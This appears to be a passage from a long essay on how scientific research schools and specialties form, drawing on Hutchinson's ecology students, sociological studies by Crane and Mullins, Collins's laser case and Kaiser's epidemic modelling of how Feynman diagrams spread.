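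Two established lake biologists refereed Lindeman's paper for *Ecology* and advised against publishing it. They thought it was too theoretical and drew conclusions that were too broad from one lake. Hutchinson, who had contributed ideas and quantitative methods, defended it at length. The referees did not change their minds, but the editor overruled them. Lindeman died in 1942, at 27, before the paper appeared, and it became the founding work of ecosystem ecology. Yale deserves only part of the credit, because Lindeman was already trained when he arrived there in 1941.

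Odum wrote his dissertation on how strontium moves through the sea, rocks and living things. He then measured energy flow in much more detail at Silver Springs in Florida. In his 1957 results, the plants captured about 20,800 kilocalories per square metre in a year, the plant-eaters took in about 3,370, their predators 383, and the top predators 21. The three transfers were roughly 16, 11 and 5 percent efficient. Lindeman had offered a theory with some rough estimates, and Odum showed that ecologists could draw up an energy budget for a whole ecosystem.

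### Five warblers in a spruce tree

MacArthur had trained in mathematics before Slobodkin brought him into Hutchinson's group. For his dissertation he asked how five closely related warblers could live in the same spruce forests. Ecologists commonly believed that two species with exactly the same needs could not coexist, because one would drive out the other. MacArthur spent many hours timing the birds as they fed, and found that each species searched mainly in its own parts of the tree.

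He also wrote equations for the competition among four of them. They go back to the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked them out independently. In a simple version for two species, the number of the first, $N_1$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = rN_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + \alpha N_2}{K}\right),$$

and the second follows the same rule with the two numbers swapped. Here $r$ is the rate of growth when birds are few, $K$ is the number of pairs the forest could support if one species had it to itself, and $\alpha$ measures how much a pair of the other species gets in the way, compared with a pair of one's own. If $\alpha$ is below 1, both species settle at $K/(1+\alpha)$. With $K = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 20 pairs each. If $\alpha$ is above 1, whichever species gets ahead eventually eliminates the other. Feeding in different parts of the tree keeps $\alpha$ low.

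At a Cold Spring Harbor symposium in 1957, Hutchinson had provided a general way to think about such cases. He described a species' niche as a region in a space with one dimension for each condition that matters to the species. For a squirrel, these might be temperature, the size of its food and the density of branches. The fundamental niche is the whole region where the species could live, and the realised niche is the part it keeps when a competitor is present. This let ecologists measure how much two niches overlapped.

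Hutchinson was more careful about competition than many of the people who later used his idea, and in the same paper he warned against assuming it too quickly. Closer study had shown that grey squirrels replaced red squirrels in Britain mainly because human persecution hurt the red squirrels more, not because of competition, as people had thought. In 1961 he asked why so many species of plankton share apparently uniform water, and suggested that conditions often change before any one species can outcompete the others.

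### Competition becomes the main theory

In the 1960s MacArthur and his collaborators built a research programme around competition between species. They assumed that most communities are near an equilibrium in which competition has already determined which species remain. They could then calculate how similar two species can be and still coexist, and look for the expected patterns in nature. MacArthur worked on the limits to similarity with the biologist Richard Levins. He also wrote *The Theory of Island Biogeography* with Edward O. Wilson, which explains the number of species on an island as a balance between arrivals and extinctions.

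The approach gave doctoral students a manageable project. They could choose a group of similar species, measure how the species divided food or space, and compare the result with theory. According to Slack, ecologists did this with birds, wood rats, pond weeds, mosses and other organisms.

MacArthur died in 1972, at 42. In 1975, Martin Cody and Jared Diamond edited a book in his memory that shows how the programme stood then. Diamond contributed a long chapter on the birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. He described pairs of species that never occur on the same island, so that on a map they look like the two colours of a chequerboard. He took these pairs, along with other patterns, as evidence of "assembly rules" that competition imposes on communities. Hutchinson was more cautious in his chapter. He said that theorists may consider all possible models, but field ecologists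 have to find out which ones apply in nature, and he praised MacArthur for knowing his warblers.

### A test against chance

Daniel Simberloff, the programme's most persistent critic, came from its own circle and had been Wilson's doctoral student. From 1978 he and his colleagues argued that ecologists had never checked whether chance alone would produce the same patterns. Such a check needs a null model, a calculation of what the data would look like without the suspected cause.

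Suppose an archipelago has ten islands, and species A and B each live on three of them. If both settle at random, B avoids all of A's islands with probability

$$\frac{\binom{7}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{35}{120} \approx 0.29.$$

Two species that do not affect each other will still form a chequerboard, never sharing an island, almost three times in ten. Twenty such species form 190 pairs, and about 55 of these should show this pattern by chance. A few striking examples among them would not be evidence of competition.

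Edward Connor and Simberloff published a more elaborate version in 1979. They used a computer to shuffle species among islands, keeping the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species occupied as they were in nature. They reported that, for several archipelagos, the real number of exclusive pairs was close to the number in the shuffled data. They also argued that most of Diamond's rules were true by definition. The same year, Donald Strong, Simberloff and a colleague made a similar case about the Galápagos finches, the standard textbook example of species that evolved to avoid competition.

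Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied in 1982 that the shuffled archipelagos were not free of competition. If A lives on only three islands because B keeps it off others, then fixing that number at three builds competition into the supposedly neutral model. If both species in the example would have occupied five islands when left alone, random settlement would leave them with no shared island only once in 252 cases, so finding them apart would look like strong evidence of competition. Diamond and Gilpin also objected to counting every pair, including birds that would never compete, such as a hawk and a pigeon. If five of the 190 pairs exclude each other, the expected number of chequerboards rises only from 55 to about 59, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

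The argument was bitter and lasted more than twenty years, with ecologists drawing opposite conclusions from the same islands. The birds of Vanuatu, one of Connor and Simberloff's cases, later turned out not to be distributed at random, though it was hard to say why. Sinclair, Mosimann and Meeter (1985), in *Tests for character displacement*, examined a related claim, that competition spaces out the body sizes of similar species, and found that their tests had little power with the small samples ecologists usually have. Such tests often miss real competition, so a result "consistent with chance" is only weak evidence against it.

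Simberloff and Strong were right about the burden of proof but, as Diamond argued, their tests could easily miss what he was looking for. The critics changed the field's standards. Weiher, Clarke and Keddy (1998) describe two main lines of research on assembly rules since Diamond's chapter, both of which depend on null models. The change also affected neighbouring subjects. Critics had ridiculed research on adaptation as "just so stories", but by 2000 it was using field experiments and molecular biology (Losos, *Ecological character displacement and the study of adaptation*).

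### Can a broad founder have narrow successors?

One branch of Hutchinson's field became narrow. Many of its members asked the same question and expected the same answer, even though they studied many different organisms. Hutchinson hadn't told them to. He let MacArthur follow one idea as far as it would go, and MacArthur's approach was easier to teach and apply than Hutchinson's own, which drew on wide reading. As with Liebig's analyses, a method that supplies many students with problems can set a field's agenda more firmly than any instruction from the founder.

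Academic lineage only partly explains the sides people took, and it would have been a poor way to predict them. Diamond had trained as a physiologist, outside Hutchinson's group, and David Lack, an ornithologist at Oxford, had long argued that competition was important in birds. Simberloff, who was on the other side, had been closer to MacArthur's circle as a student than Diamond had.

Ecology also stayed broader than this dispute. Ecosystem ecologists followed Lindeman and Odum in studying energy and chemicals, and could largely ignore whether warblers compete. In the 1960s they told Congress that their approach could help solve the environmental crisis, and they won unprecedented funding through the International Biological Program, a large cooperative study of ecosystems. Population theorists got much less. Both fields had roots in Hutchinson's group, and their researchers ended up competing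 for money and influence.

### Admission and credit

Hutchinson has a reputation for training women when few scientists would. Conniff and Slack both mention the primatologist Alison Jolly and Donna Haraway, who became a well-known scholar of science and culture. The reputation fits his later years better than his early ones, since all the graduate students before 1960 whom Slack or Academic Tree lists are men. Grace Pickford, his first wife, came to Yale with him in 1928 and did much of the research on the South African lakes. She became an eminent specialist in fish hormones and led her own successful group, but for a long time she had no real position or power in the department.

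Hutchinson rarely put his name on his students' work, and Lindeman was the sole author of the 1942 paper. This gave the students full credit, but it means that counting joint publications understates Hutchinson's influence. Clements's wife, Edith, had earned a doctorate under Clements and typed his field observations as he dictated them at the wheel of their car. After his death she organized his papers and published summaries of their joint work.

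### What Hutchinson changed

Hutchinson strongly influenced what ecologists studied. He read French, German and Italian, had Russian work translated, and made American ecologists pay attention to research they had neglected, though he didn't invent the mathematics of competition or the study of chemical cycles. His definition of the niche then gave them something to measure. Slack goes further and credits him and his students with developing many of the modern fields of ecology. Her biography may be somewhat partial, since she relied partly on interviews with Hutchinson and his friends and students, and Ivry calls it "worshipful", but the list of new branches is impressive even so.

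Hutchinson did less to speed the field's growth, at least directly. By Slack's figures, seven students had finished doctorates with him by 1948, thirteen more arrived in the 1950s, and eighteen finished in the 1960s and early 1970s, for a total of about 38, or roughly one a year. The growth came later, as many of his students set up their own groups and government money for ecosystem and radiation research helped them expand.

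Hutchinson did better than Clements on diversity, probably mainly because his students were independent. Their independence also protected the field when it lost its place at Yale. Conniff says that in the mid-1960s molecular biologists there, who thought ecology obsolete, began to force Hutchinson's students off the faculty, and the university had no department of ecology and evolutionary biology until 1997. By then Edmondson had built a large group in Seattle and Riley had led a department in Nova Scotia, so students no longer had to go to Yale to learn Hutchinson's kind of ecology.

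## Comparing the cases: how sociologists explain the formation of specialties

Liebig chose his students' research problems and Hutchinson mostly let students find their own, yet both men left a large and lasting group of researchers. A historian who knew only one of these cases could easily mistake the leader's habits for the cause of his success. Historians also tend to study successful groups, and members of those groups have often written the first accounts of them, as Delbrück's friends and pupils did.

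Studying only successful groups can make inspiring leaders seem more important than they are. Suppose that 100 small groups try to start a new field, 80 of them have an inspiring leader, and ten succeed. Even if inspiring leaders make no difference, about eight of the ten successful groups will have one. To learn whether such leaders matter, a researcher would also have to study the 90 groups that failed, but most failed groups leave few records.

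From the 1960s on, sociologists tried to do better by comparing several groups or by questioning everyone who had published on a subject, including people who had since dropped it.

### Price's network and Crane's survey

Price traced invisible colleges to overcrowding in science. In a passage quoted in Harvey's *Invisible college* (2012), he describes how members of such a group get themselves invited to the same research centres and summer schools, until after a few years "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". They feel more loyalty to the group than to the universities that pay them.

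Price thought these networks had replaced the older arrangement of a great professor surrounded by students, and he gave Liebig as an example. Servos explains that, in Price's view, leaders in both arrangements direct less experienced or less talented scientists, but a network can respond faster to new methods. The networks probably did not replace the older arrangement. Bohr's visitors lived much as Price describes, which was possible because Sommerfeld, Born and others had already trained them in the old way.

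Price also encouraged people to test the idea, and the sociology of invisible colleges began much like the groups it describes. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalls a small conference in Price's office at Yale, where he invited her, Nicholas Mullins and a few others who were starting to study how scientists communicate.

Crane surveyed 221 authors in rural sociology, who studied how farmers take up new methods, and 102 in a branch of mathematics. She wanted to know whether people working on the same subject formed a social group or just read one another's papers. *Diana Crane* (2011), a blog post on her 1969 paper about the rural sociologists, describes how she used questionnaires and reference lists to find out who had influenced whom, who had written papers together, and who had directed whose thesis. She then sorted people by how much they had published on the subject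 and whether they were still working on it.

| Group | Papers on the subject | Still working on it? | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

These groups add up to 147 people, presumably because the others did not reply. Almost two-thirds of the 147 had left the subject. Only eight had published more than ten papers on it, and all eight had stayed.

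The rural sociologists named people outside their subject about as often as people inside it (51 percent to 49). But they seldom named the same outsider more than twice, and only one outsider got more than ten mentions. Inside the subject, they most often named the high producers, who had also directed many of the others' theses.

Crane counted indirect ties as well. She put the choices in a table $A$, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if person $i$ named person $j$ and 0 otherwise, and multiplied the table by itself:

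$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

Heisenberg used this multiplication rule for his tables of atomic states. Here it gives the number of people $k$ who link $i$ to $j$, and further multiplications find longer chains. A made-up example shows why the people in the middle matter. In a group of twenty researchers, two leaders are in touch with each other, and each of the other eighteen is in touch with just one leader. Only 19 of the 190 possible pairs have a direct tie, but everyone can reach everyone else in three steps or fewer. Every tie involves a leader, so none would remain if both leaders left.

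Crane concluded that a research area consists of "solidarity groups", each built around a teacher who recruits newcomers, trains them and defines the important problems. The teachers keep the groups in contact with one another. She thought this openness allowed a subject to grow, and contrasted it with closed schools. To her, the followers of B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour, seemed to have some features of a closed school.

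Crane's survey is good evidence that mentors were at the centre of the network, but not that they caused the subject to grow. Someone who has written fifteen papers will get more mentions than someone who has written two, and students will naturally name the person who directed their thesis. Crane later called her model "highly speculative", though she thought later studies had mostly supported it. The model described change over time, but her data came from a single point in time.

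Another sociologist, Warren Hagstrom, doubted Crane's claim that personal contact between scientists produces an S-shaped growth curve. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, quotes his reply that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs just as well. Short records make these shapes hard to tell apart, because an S-shaped curve is almost exponential at the start and almost straight in the middle. Hagstrom added that a subject may look poorly organised simply because it is very new or nearly finished.

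Rural sociologists began this line of research with a 1943 study of how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn, and by the late 1960s they may have nearly finished it. *The Diffusion Paradigm* reports that they were losing interest because farms were already producing too much for anyone to want to fund such studies and most of the interesting questions seemed settled. Researchers in other disciplines carried on, and the subject has since passed 4,000 publications. So a small core of productive, well-connected mentors could not keep the specialty going in its original discipline once funding and open questions ran short.

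### Mullins's four stages

Mullins tried to explain how such a group gets organised. He traced four kinds of tie: serious discussion of current work, joint authorship, training a student, and working in the same laboratory. He used the phage group to derive a sequence of four stages, which Harvey (2012) describes and criticises at length in *Social Research Glossary*.

In the normal stage, people work on related problems without much contact. Each has other interests too, and nobody is training a group of students. The network stage begins when some of them gather around a striking piece of work. They talk and collaborate regularly, mostly in twos and threes with changing partners, and start to take on students. Mullins thought the group would develop no further without a research success at this point. If they have one, they may agree on what kind of work to do and publish a statement of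 it.

A cluster forms when researchers become aware of themselves as a group and outsiders begin to call them by a name. It usually has at least three researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students, at one or a few institutions. The students now talk mainly to people with the same interests. The cluster is still fragile because it depends on personal ties. It becomes a specialty when its students succeed, take posts elsewhere, and set up regular training for jobs in the new subject. The members then lose much of their sense of community because most no longer know one another.

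Students matter so much in this account because few scientists in any subject ever have graduate students, and the few who have them do most of the research. In Mullins's reading, Delbrück realised in the early 1940s that he would not get enough students soon enough in the ordinary way, so he started the summer course.

Mullins built the sequence from the phage group, so it fits that case well. It fits the other cases less well. Liebig had a room full of pharmacy students before he had a network or a research programme. Bohr's visitors formed a network that produced quantum mechanics, but Bohr trained hardly any doctoral students. Hutchinson's students never agreed on a common kind of work. The stages seem to describe one possible route to a specialty.

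Mullins also said that to get through the stages, a group needs a research programme, someone to organise the work, a place to train students, money and some luck. He said most groups fail and have no effect on the course of science. In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Belver Griffith and Mullins compared several tightly knit groups and reported that they shared acknowledged leaders, a geographical centre and a short period of intense activity. Hutchinson's group had the first two, but he trained students at Yale at a steady pace for over thirty years, so a short burst isn't always necessary.

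In 1973 Mullins applied the stages to American sociology in a book. *The development of specialties in social science* (Mullins, 1973) applied them to one part of the field, ethnomethodology, which studies how people make sense of everyday social life. Mullins did not think a teacher determines what students later believe. His example was Talcott Parsons, who explained social institutions by their function in keeping society going. At Harvard in the early 1950s, Parsons taught both Robert Bellah, who worked in the same tradition, and the ethnomethodologist Harold Garfinkel.

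Harvey thinks the model is so flexible that it can fit almost anything. He points out that the phage group became a named object of study only in retrospect, so Mullins was deciding after the event who had belonged to it. Harvey's best evidence concerns the sociologists at the University of Chicago. Mullins made the philosopher George Herbert Mead central to the group and treated his death as a cause of its break-up, but left out the economic depression and the retirement in 1934 of Robert Park, one of the department's leading figures. He also counted people with quite different views as followers of Mead and his interpreter Herbert Blumer. Mullins had admitted that the Chicago case needed more work.

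Harvey's objections to the Chicago history are convincing, and they also count against the larger claim. If a history of a department can fit the four stages while getting its membership wrong, then other histories that fit are weak evidence for the stages. The idea that a subject needs a regular supply of trained people to last doesn't depend on the Chicago history and is much more plausible.

### Two ways to run a radio observatory

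British radio astronomy is a good test of whether successful groups need to be organised alike. David Edge and Michael Mulkay told its history in *Astronomy Transformed* (1976). After the Second World War, physicists who had worked on radar began to study radio waves from space. Martin Ryle led one of the two main groups, at Cambridge, and Bernard Lovell led the other, at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester. Ryle's group was close-knit and concentrated on a connected series of instruments and surveys, while Lovell's divided into fairly independent teams, which came to share a large steerable dish.

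The two groups were in the same country, started at the same time, and drew on the same kind of wartime training, so they make a better comparison than Giessen and Glasgow, which differed in almost everything. Both flourished, which suggests that a leader can succeed by running a group either tightly or loosely. Which style works may depend on the instrument, since several teams can take turns with one big dish. Edge had trained in Ryle's group, so here too a participant helped to write the history.

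### What the specialty studies achieved

Chubin's 1985 review covers the decade of research that followed Crane's book. He had collected 324 studies from 1972 to 1981, of which 125 appeared in the last three years. He found three kinds of researcher who hardly trusted one another's evidence, rather than firm conclusions about how specialties form. Some counted publications and citations. Others mapped the personal ties between scientists, and thought that counting papers could not establish that a group existed. The third kind wrote detailed case studies of what scientists argued about, and thought that both other approaches ignored the science.

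Sociologists couldn't agree on what to call a specialty. Chubin lists fifteen terms in use, including "cluster", "coherent group", "problem area" and "theory group", and says that only "invisible college" had perhaps caught on widely. The disagreement matters more because a specialty has no natural boundary. The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar argued that its apparent growth may depend on which papers one counts. Someone who counted only papers on phages T1 to T7 would get a different history of phage research from someone who also counted papers on lysogeny.

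The careers of founders and leaders were central to many of the studies Chubin collected. But he largely left out research on whole cohorts trained in a particular field at a particular time, because he defined a specialty as people who regularly interact, not people who share a characteristic. This gap matters for judging mentors, because studies chosen this way explain what Delbrück and his closest colleagues did better than they show what usually became of someone who took a phage course.

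Timing was another problem. Chubin cites Edge's remark that a specialty's best work may already be done by the time anyone studies it. Crane's rural sociologists are a fairly good example. Observers who arrive late meet the people who stayed, who are likely to remember the founder kindly.

### New fields as social movements

In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross compared new fields and schools of thought to political movements, in that their members work together to promote a research programme that other scholars resist. They argued that such a movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the direction of their subject. It is more likely to succeed if it can get jobs, money and prestige, if it has places where members can spend time with possible recruits, and if members can present its ideas in a way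 that appeals to others in the field.

A founding mentor can help with all of this by vouching for the new ideas, finding people jobs, and running the laboratory or seminar where recruits first learn about the ideas. But the theory does not require one person to do it all. A professional society can hold meetings, and a foundation can pay for jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation did some of this for both Bohr and Delbrück, which is one reason it is hard to say how much credit each man deserves.

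The point about recruiting places fits the older cases best. Cold Spring Harbor gave physicists and biologists three weeks together in the laboratory, and Bohr's institute gave visitors a year or two of discussion. The point about high standing fits less well, since Liebig was 21 and unwelcome to his colleagues when he arrived in Giessen, and Delbrück was teaching physics in Nashville when he gathered his first two allies. Frickel and Gross could correctly reply that both men had powerful backers, but a theory that counts the standing of backers as well as founders would fit almost any case. Their account also concerns movements that meet resistance, whereas Liebig's students were mostly doing faster what other chemists already wanted done.

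### How historians came to admire research schools

Servos traces how historians' opinion of research schools has changed a great deal. John Theodore Merz, a Scottish scholar who wrote a large history of nineteenth-century thought, may have coined the phrase "school of research". He admired the German laboratories, where "a well-trained army of workers" followed a few great minds. He also saw that a school could hold science back. In the early nineteenth century, German scientists had to break free of a speculative school called the "Philosophy of Nature" before exact science could advance in Germany.

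By the 1960s the word "school" sounded old-fashioned or unscientific, and Kuhn at first placed schools in the period before a science matures. In Servos's account, this began to change with a 1969 book review in which Owen Hannaway discussed the Society of Arcueil, a circle of scientists who met at the country house of the French chemist Claude Louis Berthollet. Hannaway argued that it was less a society of equals than a master with his pupils, and suggested that this "research school" had been a model for the young Liebig. He noticed that the pupils' conclusions often reflected their mentors' prejudices, but he was more interested in how such schools had helped to make science a profession.

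Morrell's article on Giessen and Glasgow followed three years later, and historians took up the idea quickly. Servos thinks it appealed to them partly because modern science is too technical for most history students, who can still follow the story of a laboratory with a leader, a budget and a supply of pupils. It also suited historians who did not want to explain science entirely by ideas or entirely by social forces.

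The favourable view of research schools calls for a little caution, because historians began to praise them partly for being convenient to study and teach, and not only because they had found that schools were good for science. Servos also worried about a bias towards rivalry between schools, which makes a good story, and wondered whether historians would find more cooperation if they looked for it.

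In discussing what research schools teach, Servos cited Lisa Rosner's finding from medical education that students do not always learn what their teachers try to pass on. Some of a master's guidance may not need personal contact. Servos thought a textbook that conveys its author's strong personality, such as Richard Feynman's lectures on physics, might sometimes stand in for the teacher, although few scientists can write such a book.

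Manuals helped spread the techniques of Giessen and the phage course well beyond the founders' own pupils, but Bohr's philosophy depended much more on personal contact. It is harder to trace how students learned to choose problems. Lindeman was already trained when he reached Yale, and there is no record of how he would have thought without Hutchinson. Nobody has compared students who worked beside a master with similar students who only read the master's books.

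### Coding the cases

The table lists the conditions these theories mention and shows which ones Giessen, Copenhagen, the phage group and Yale met. The last column covers three efforts that did less well as research fields: Thomson's laboratory in Glasgow, Clements's group in Colorado, and Delbrück's work on the fungus *Phycomyces*.

| Condition | Giessen | Copenhagen | Phage group | Yale | Less successful cases |
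|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's reputation at the start | Slight | High | Slight in biology | Modest | Good in all three |
| Teachable method | Potash bulbs | None in particular; visitors came trained | Plaque count | Varied by student; a common approach came later | Glasgow's was unreliable; *Phycomyces* had workshops |
| Solvable problems | Hundreds of unanalysed compounds | Plentiful, especially after 1925 | Plentiful | Plentiful | Glasgow's ran out; Clements set them all; *Phycomyces* results interested few outsiders |
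| Recruits | About 700, hardly selected | More than 60 in ten years, highly selected | Over 400 on the courses | About 38 doctorates | Few in Glasgow by 1839; over 100 for *Phycomyces* |
| Money | Little for ten years, then state support | Generous | Modest | Grew later, with government grants | Glasgow had an expensive building; Clements had Carnegie support |
| Outlets | Liebig's own journal | Drafts, letters and journals | Journals and a yearly meeting | Journals, once over referees' objections | Glasgow had no regular one after 1826 |
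| Jobs for trainees | New chairs in several countries | Almost all abroad | Often had posts already | Universities elsewhere | Glasgow's pupils often went into industry; Clements's best student stayed in Nebraska |

Reputation does not distinguish the leaders who succeeded from those who failed. Thomson was a well-known author when he opened his laboratory, Clements was a leader of American ecology, and Delbrück was far better known when he turned to the fungus than when he took up phage. Three of the four successful leaders had less standing when they started.

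Funding and the number of people trained do not distinguish the successful leaders from the unsuccessful ones either. Phage research was cheap, while Thomson and Clements both had solid support. More people attended Delbrück's *Phycomyces* workshops than took doctorates with Hutchinson. A method that beginners could learn clearly helped Liebig and Delbrück, but Bohr and Hutchinson succeeded without one. Liebig also benefited from having his own journal, though the other three successful leaders did not need one.

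The supply of problems best explains which groups succeeded. All four successful groups had many questions that a newcomer could answer in a reasonable time, and people outside the group cared about the answers. Each of the other groups fell short on at least one of these points. This matches both Morrell's emphasis on the research programme and what happened to the rural sociologists when their questions ran out.

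The trainees' later independence may also matter. Liebig controlled his students' work at Giessen quite closely, but Hofmann and others went on to run their own laboratories. Clements's co-workers continued projects he had designed, and the most successful work on his idea came from people who had broken with him. The table can't show whether independence caused a field to grow, because growth also creates posts in which people can work independently.

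None of this amounts to a proper test. There are seven conditions and only seven cases. If someone filled in each row by tossing a coin for every case, the chance that at least one row would divide the four successes perfectly from the three failures is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{127}{128}\right)^7 \approx 0.05.$$

That chance rises to $1 - (31/32)^7$, or about 20 percent, if two cases in each row are doubtful and the coder settles them in whichever way fits best. Many of the entries above are doubtful. The cases are also not fully independent, since Delbrück had worked in Copenhagen before he turned to phage and led two of the seven groups himself.

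The row on problems is the most likely to be biased by hindsight. Phage looks like a very good choice now, but nobody could have been sure of that in the early 1940s. Delbrück used the same reasoning to choose the fungus ten years later.

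## Measuring how techniques and ideas spread from person to person

Liebig and Delbrück each clearly benefited from having a method that beginners could learn, but comparing whole groups reveals little about how, or how quickly, such a method spreads from person to person. Some researchers have traced a single technique through a community by asking each user where they learned it. Others have used mathematical models of epidemics or mapped who publishes with whom.

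### Following a laser from laboratory to laboratory

Collins's study of the new gas laser has the advantage that anyone could tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique, because its laser either worked or didn't. In the summer of 1971 Collins asked each British laboratory he visited for the names of others building one, and found seven. He later interviewed people at five laboratories in North America that had helped pass the technique to Britain. He also tried three other ways of finding British builders. A questionnaire to every physics department turned up three of the seven, a check of grant applications four, and a search for papers citing the original articles only one.

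The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days, but it was much harder for a beginner. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Collins mapped twelve links through which laboratories had learned to build their first lasers. In four, someone went to work at the source laboratory for a while, for example as a student or visiting fellow. Six links followed earlier exchanges of information, and five relied on existing personal acquaintance, including one that came about because a man had been best man at a wedding. Only one began with a letter from a stranger, and it looked fragile until the laboratory that had asked for help started sending students.

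Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. Apparently only people who had made one work could teach others to do it.

The universities saw each other as competitors and hardly helped one another. In eight of the 21 possible pairs among the seven British laboratories, the two laboratories did not know of each other's lasers, and they still made no contact after Collins told them. Most of the help within Britain came from a government defence laboratory that was too far ahead to worry about rivals, though in time it found the enquiries a burden. One of the laser's inventors said that so many people wanted him to speak that his development work stopped for a year, and he reckoned he had travelled 86,000 miles.

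Collins warned that he had picked a case that suited his argument unusually well, since the technique was new and much of the skill lay in physical objects. He also accepted that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the laser without help. The British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. The study is therefore good evidence that personal contact saved people a lot of time and failure, but it does not prove that such contact was necessary.

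### Feynman diagrams

Theoretical physics ought to be easier to learn from print than experimental physics, because it doesn't require building equipment. In the 1940s, physicists who wanted to calculate how electrons and light affect each other had to add up a long series of terms. A second-order calculation has about ten terms, and an eighth-order one has nearly a thousand. Many of the terms are infinite, and the infinities have to cancel exactly. Richard Feynman, then at Cornell, represented the terms with drawings of particles meeting and parting. Freeman Dyson showed how to use these diagrams to organise the whole series and remove the infinities at every order.

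The historian of physics David Kaiser traced how Feynman diagrams spread after 1948. His sources included archives, interviews and more than 500 scientific articles, according to a 2006 notice of his book *Drawing Theories Apart* in CERN Courier. For the United States and Britain, he reconstructed which authors had been in contact with each other between 1949 and 1954. He and his colleagues found the diagrams' users by going through journals page by page. Citation searches would have misled them, because many authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and others used the diagrams without citing either.

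Most of the users were young. According to slides from one of Kaiser's lectures, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, 37 percent of first-time users in the *Physical Review* were graduate students and 45 percent were postdoctoral researchers. Nearly all the others had finished their doctorates less than seven years before. No textbook on the diagrams appeared until 1955, so these users must have learned them another way.

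Physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams mainly from one another. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005), which Kaiser co-wrote, reports that practically every user in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had repeated contact with other users before publishing with the diagrams. The researchers knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned the method well enough to use it from articles or books alone. Postdoctoral researchers were especially good at spreading the method because they soon moved to other institutions and began teaching there.

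Senior physicists could also slow the spread of Feynman diagrams. When Dyson was promoting them at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Robert Oppenheimer effectively blocked his efforts for several weeks, until Hans Bethe stepped in. Julian Schwinger at Harvard had his own method, and his students made little use of the diagrams in their dissertations even though they had learned something about them. In Moscow, Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his famous seminar and told an interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.

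The Harvard students are useful evidence because they had encountered the method and mostly did not adopt it. Without such cases, it would be hard to interpret the fact that nearly all users knew other users. If nearly every young theorist at a good university knew a user, most adopters would have known one too, even if they had learned the diagrams from journals. Nobody has published a comparable count of contacts for the physicists who did not adopt the method. Kaiser's letters and interviews partly make up for this, since they record how people learned it.

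### Treating an idea as an infection

Since the 1950s researchers have compared the spread of ideas to the spread of disease, but they seldom tested the comparison on real data. Bettencourt and colleagues used Kaiser's counts to do so, with six years of data for the United States and Japan and eight for the Soviet Union. In their fullest model, every physicist in the community belongs to one of four groups:

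- susceptible ($S$): could take up the diagrams but has not yet met them
- exposed ($E$): has met the diagrams and is still learning
- adopting ($I$): uses the diagrams in published work
- sceptical ($Z$): has rejected the diagrams.

With $N$ people in total, the groups change at these rates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dS}{dt} &= \Lambda - \beta S\frac{I}{N} - bS\frac{Z}{N} - \mu S\\
\frac{dE}{dt} &= (1-p)\beta S\frac{I}{N} + (1-l)bS\frac{Z}{N} - \rho E\frac{I}{N} - \varepsilon E - \mu E\\
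\frac{dI}{dt} &= p\beta S\frac{I}{N} + \rho E\frac{I}{N} + \varepsilon E - \mu I\\
\frac{dZ}{dt} &= l\,bS\frac{Z}{N} - \mu Z
\end{aligned}
$$

Each year $\Lambda$ new people, mostly students, enter the community, and people drop out at the rate $\mu$, so a user stays active for $1/\mu$ years on average. A user introduces $\beta$ people a year to the diagrams while almost everyone else is still susceptible. A share $p$ of them start using the diagrams at once, and the rest begin to learn. Learners working alone take $1/\varepsilon$ years on average to become users, but contact with users, the closest the model comes to supervision, speeds them up at the rate $\rho$. Sceptics meet susceptible people at the rate $b$. A share $l$ of those people become sceptics too, and the others become curious enough to start learning.

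The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the number of new users that one user produces over their whole active time, when nobody else in the community knows the method yet. Someone who trains 0.5 new users a year for ten years produces

$$R_0 = 0.5 \times 10 = 5.$$

If users lost interest after a year, each would produce only 0.5 new users and the method would die out. Above 1, it spreads.

Techniques with the same $R_0$ can spread at very different speeds. A user who trains five people in one year and then stops also has an $R_0$ of 5. In the simplest version of the model, where people adopt a technique as soon as they meet it, the number of users at first grows at the training rate minus the dropout rate. For the ten-year user this is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ a year, so the number doubles every 1.7 years. For the one-year user it is $5 - 1 = 4$ a year, so the number doubles about every nine weeks.

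In the full model,

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta(\varepsilon + p\mu)}{\mu(\varepsilon + \mu)},$$

which is close to $\beta/\mu$ when people use a method for much longer than they take to learn it. The supervision term $\rho$ does not appear, because $R_0$ describes the very beginning, when there are hardly any learners to supervise. Supervision does affect how fast the method spreads later on.

### The three countries

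The table gives the average estimates from the full model.

| Quantity | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people entering each year ($\Lambda$) | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| People each user introduces a year ($\beta$) | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share who adopt at once ($p$) | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Time to learn alone ($1/\varepsilon$) | 4.8 years | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| Speeding up by users, per year ($\rho$) | 11.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
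| Years of active use ($1/\mu$) | 31 | 28 | 14 |
| New users per user ($R_0$) | 15 | 65 | 25 |

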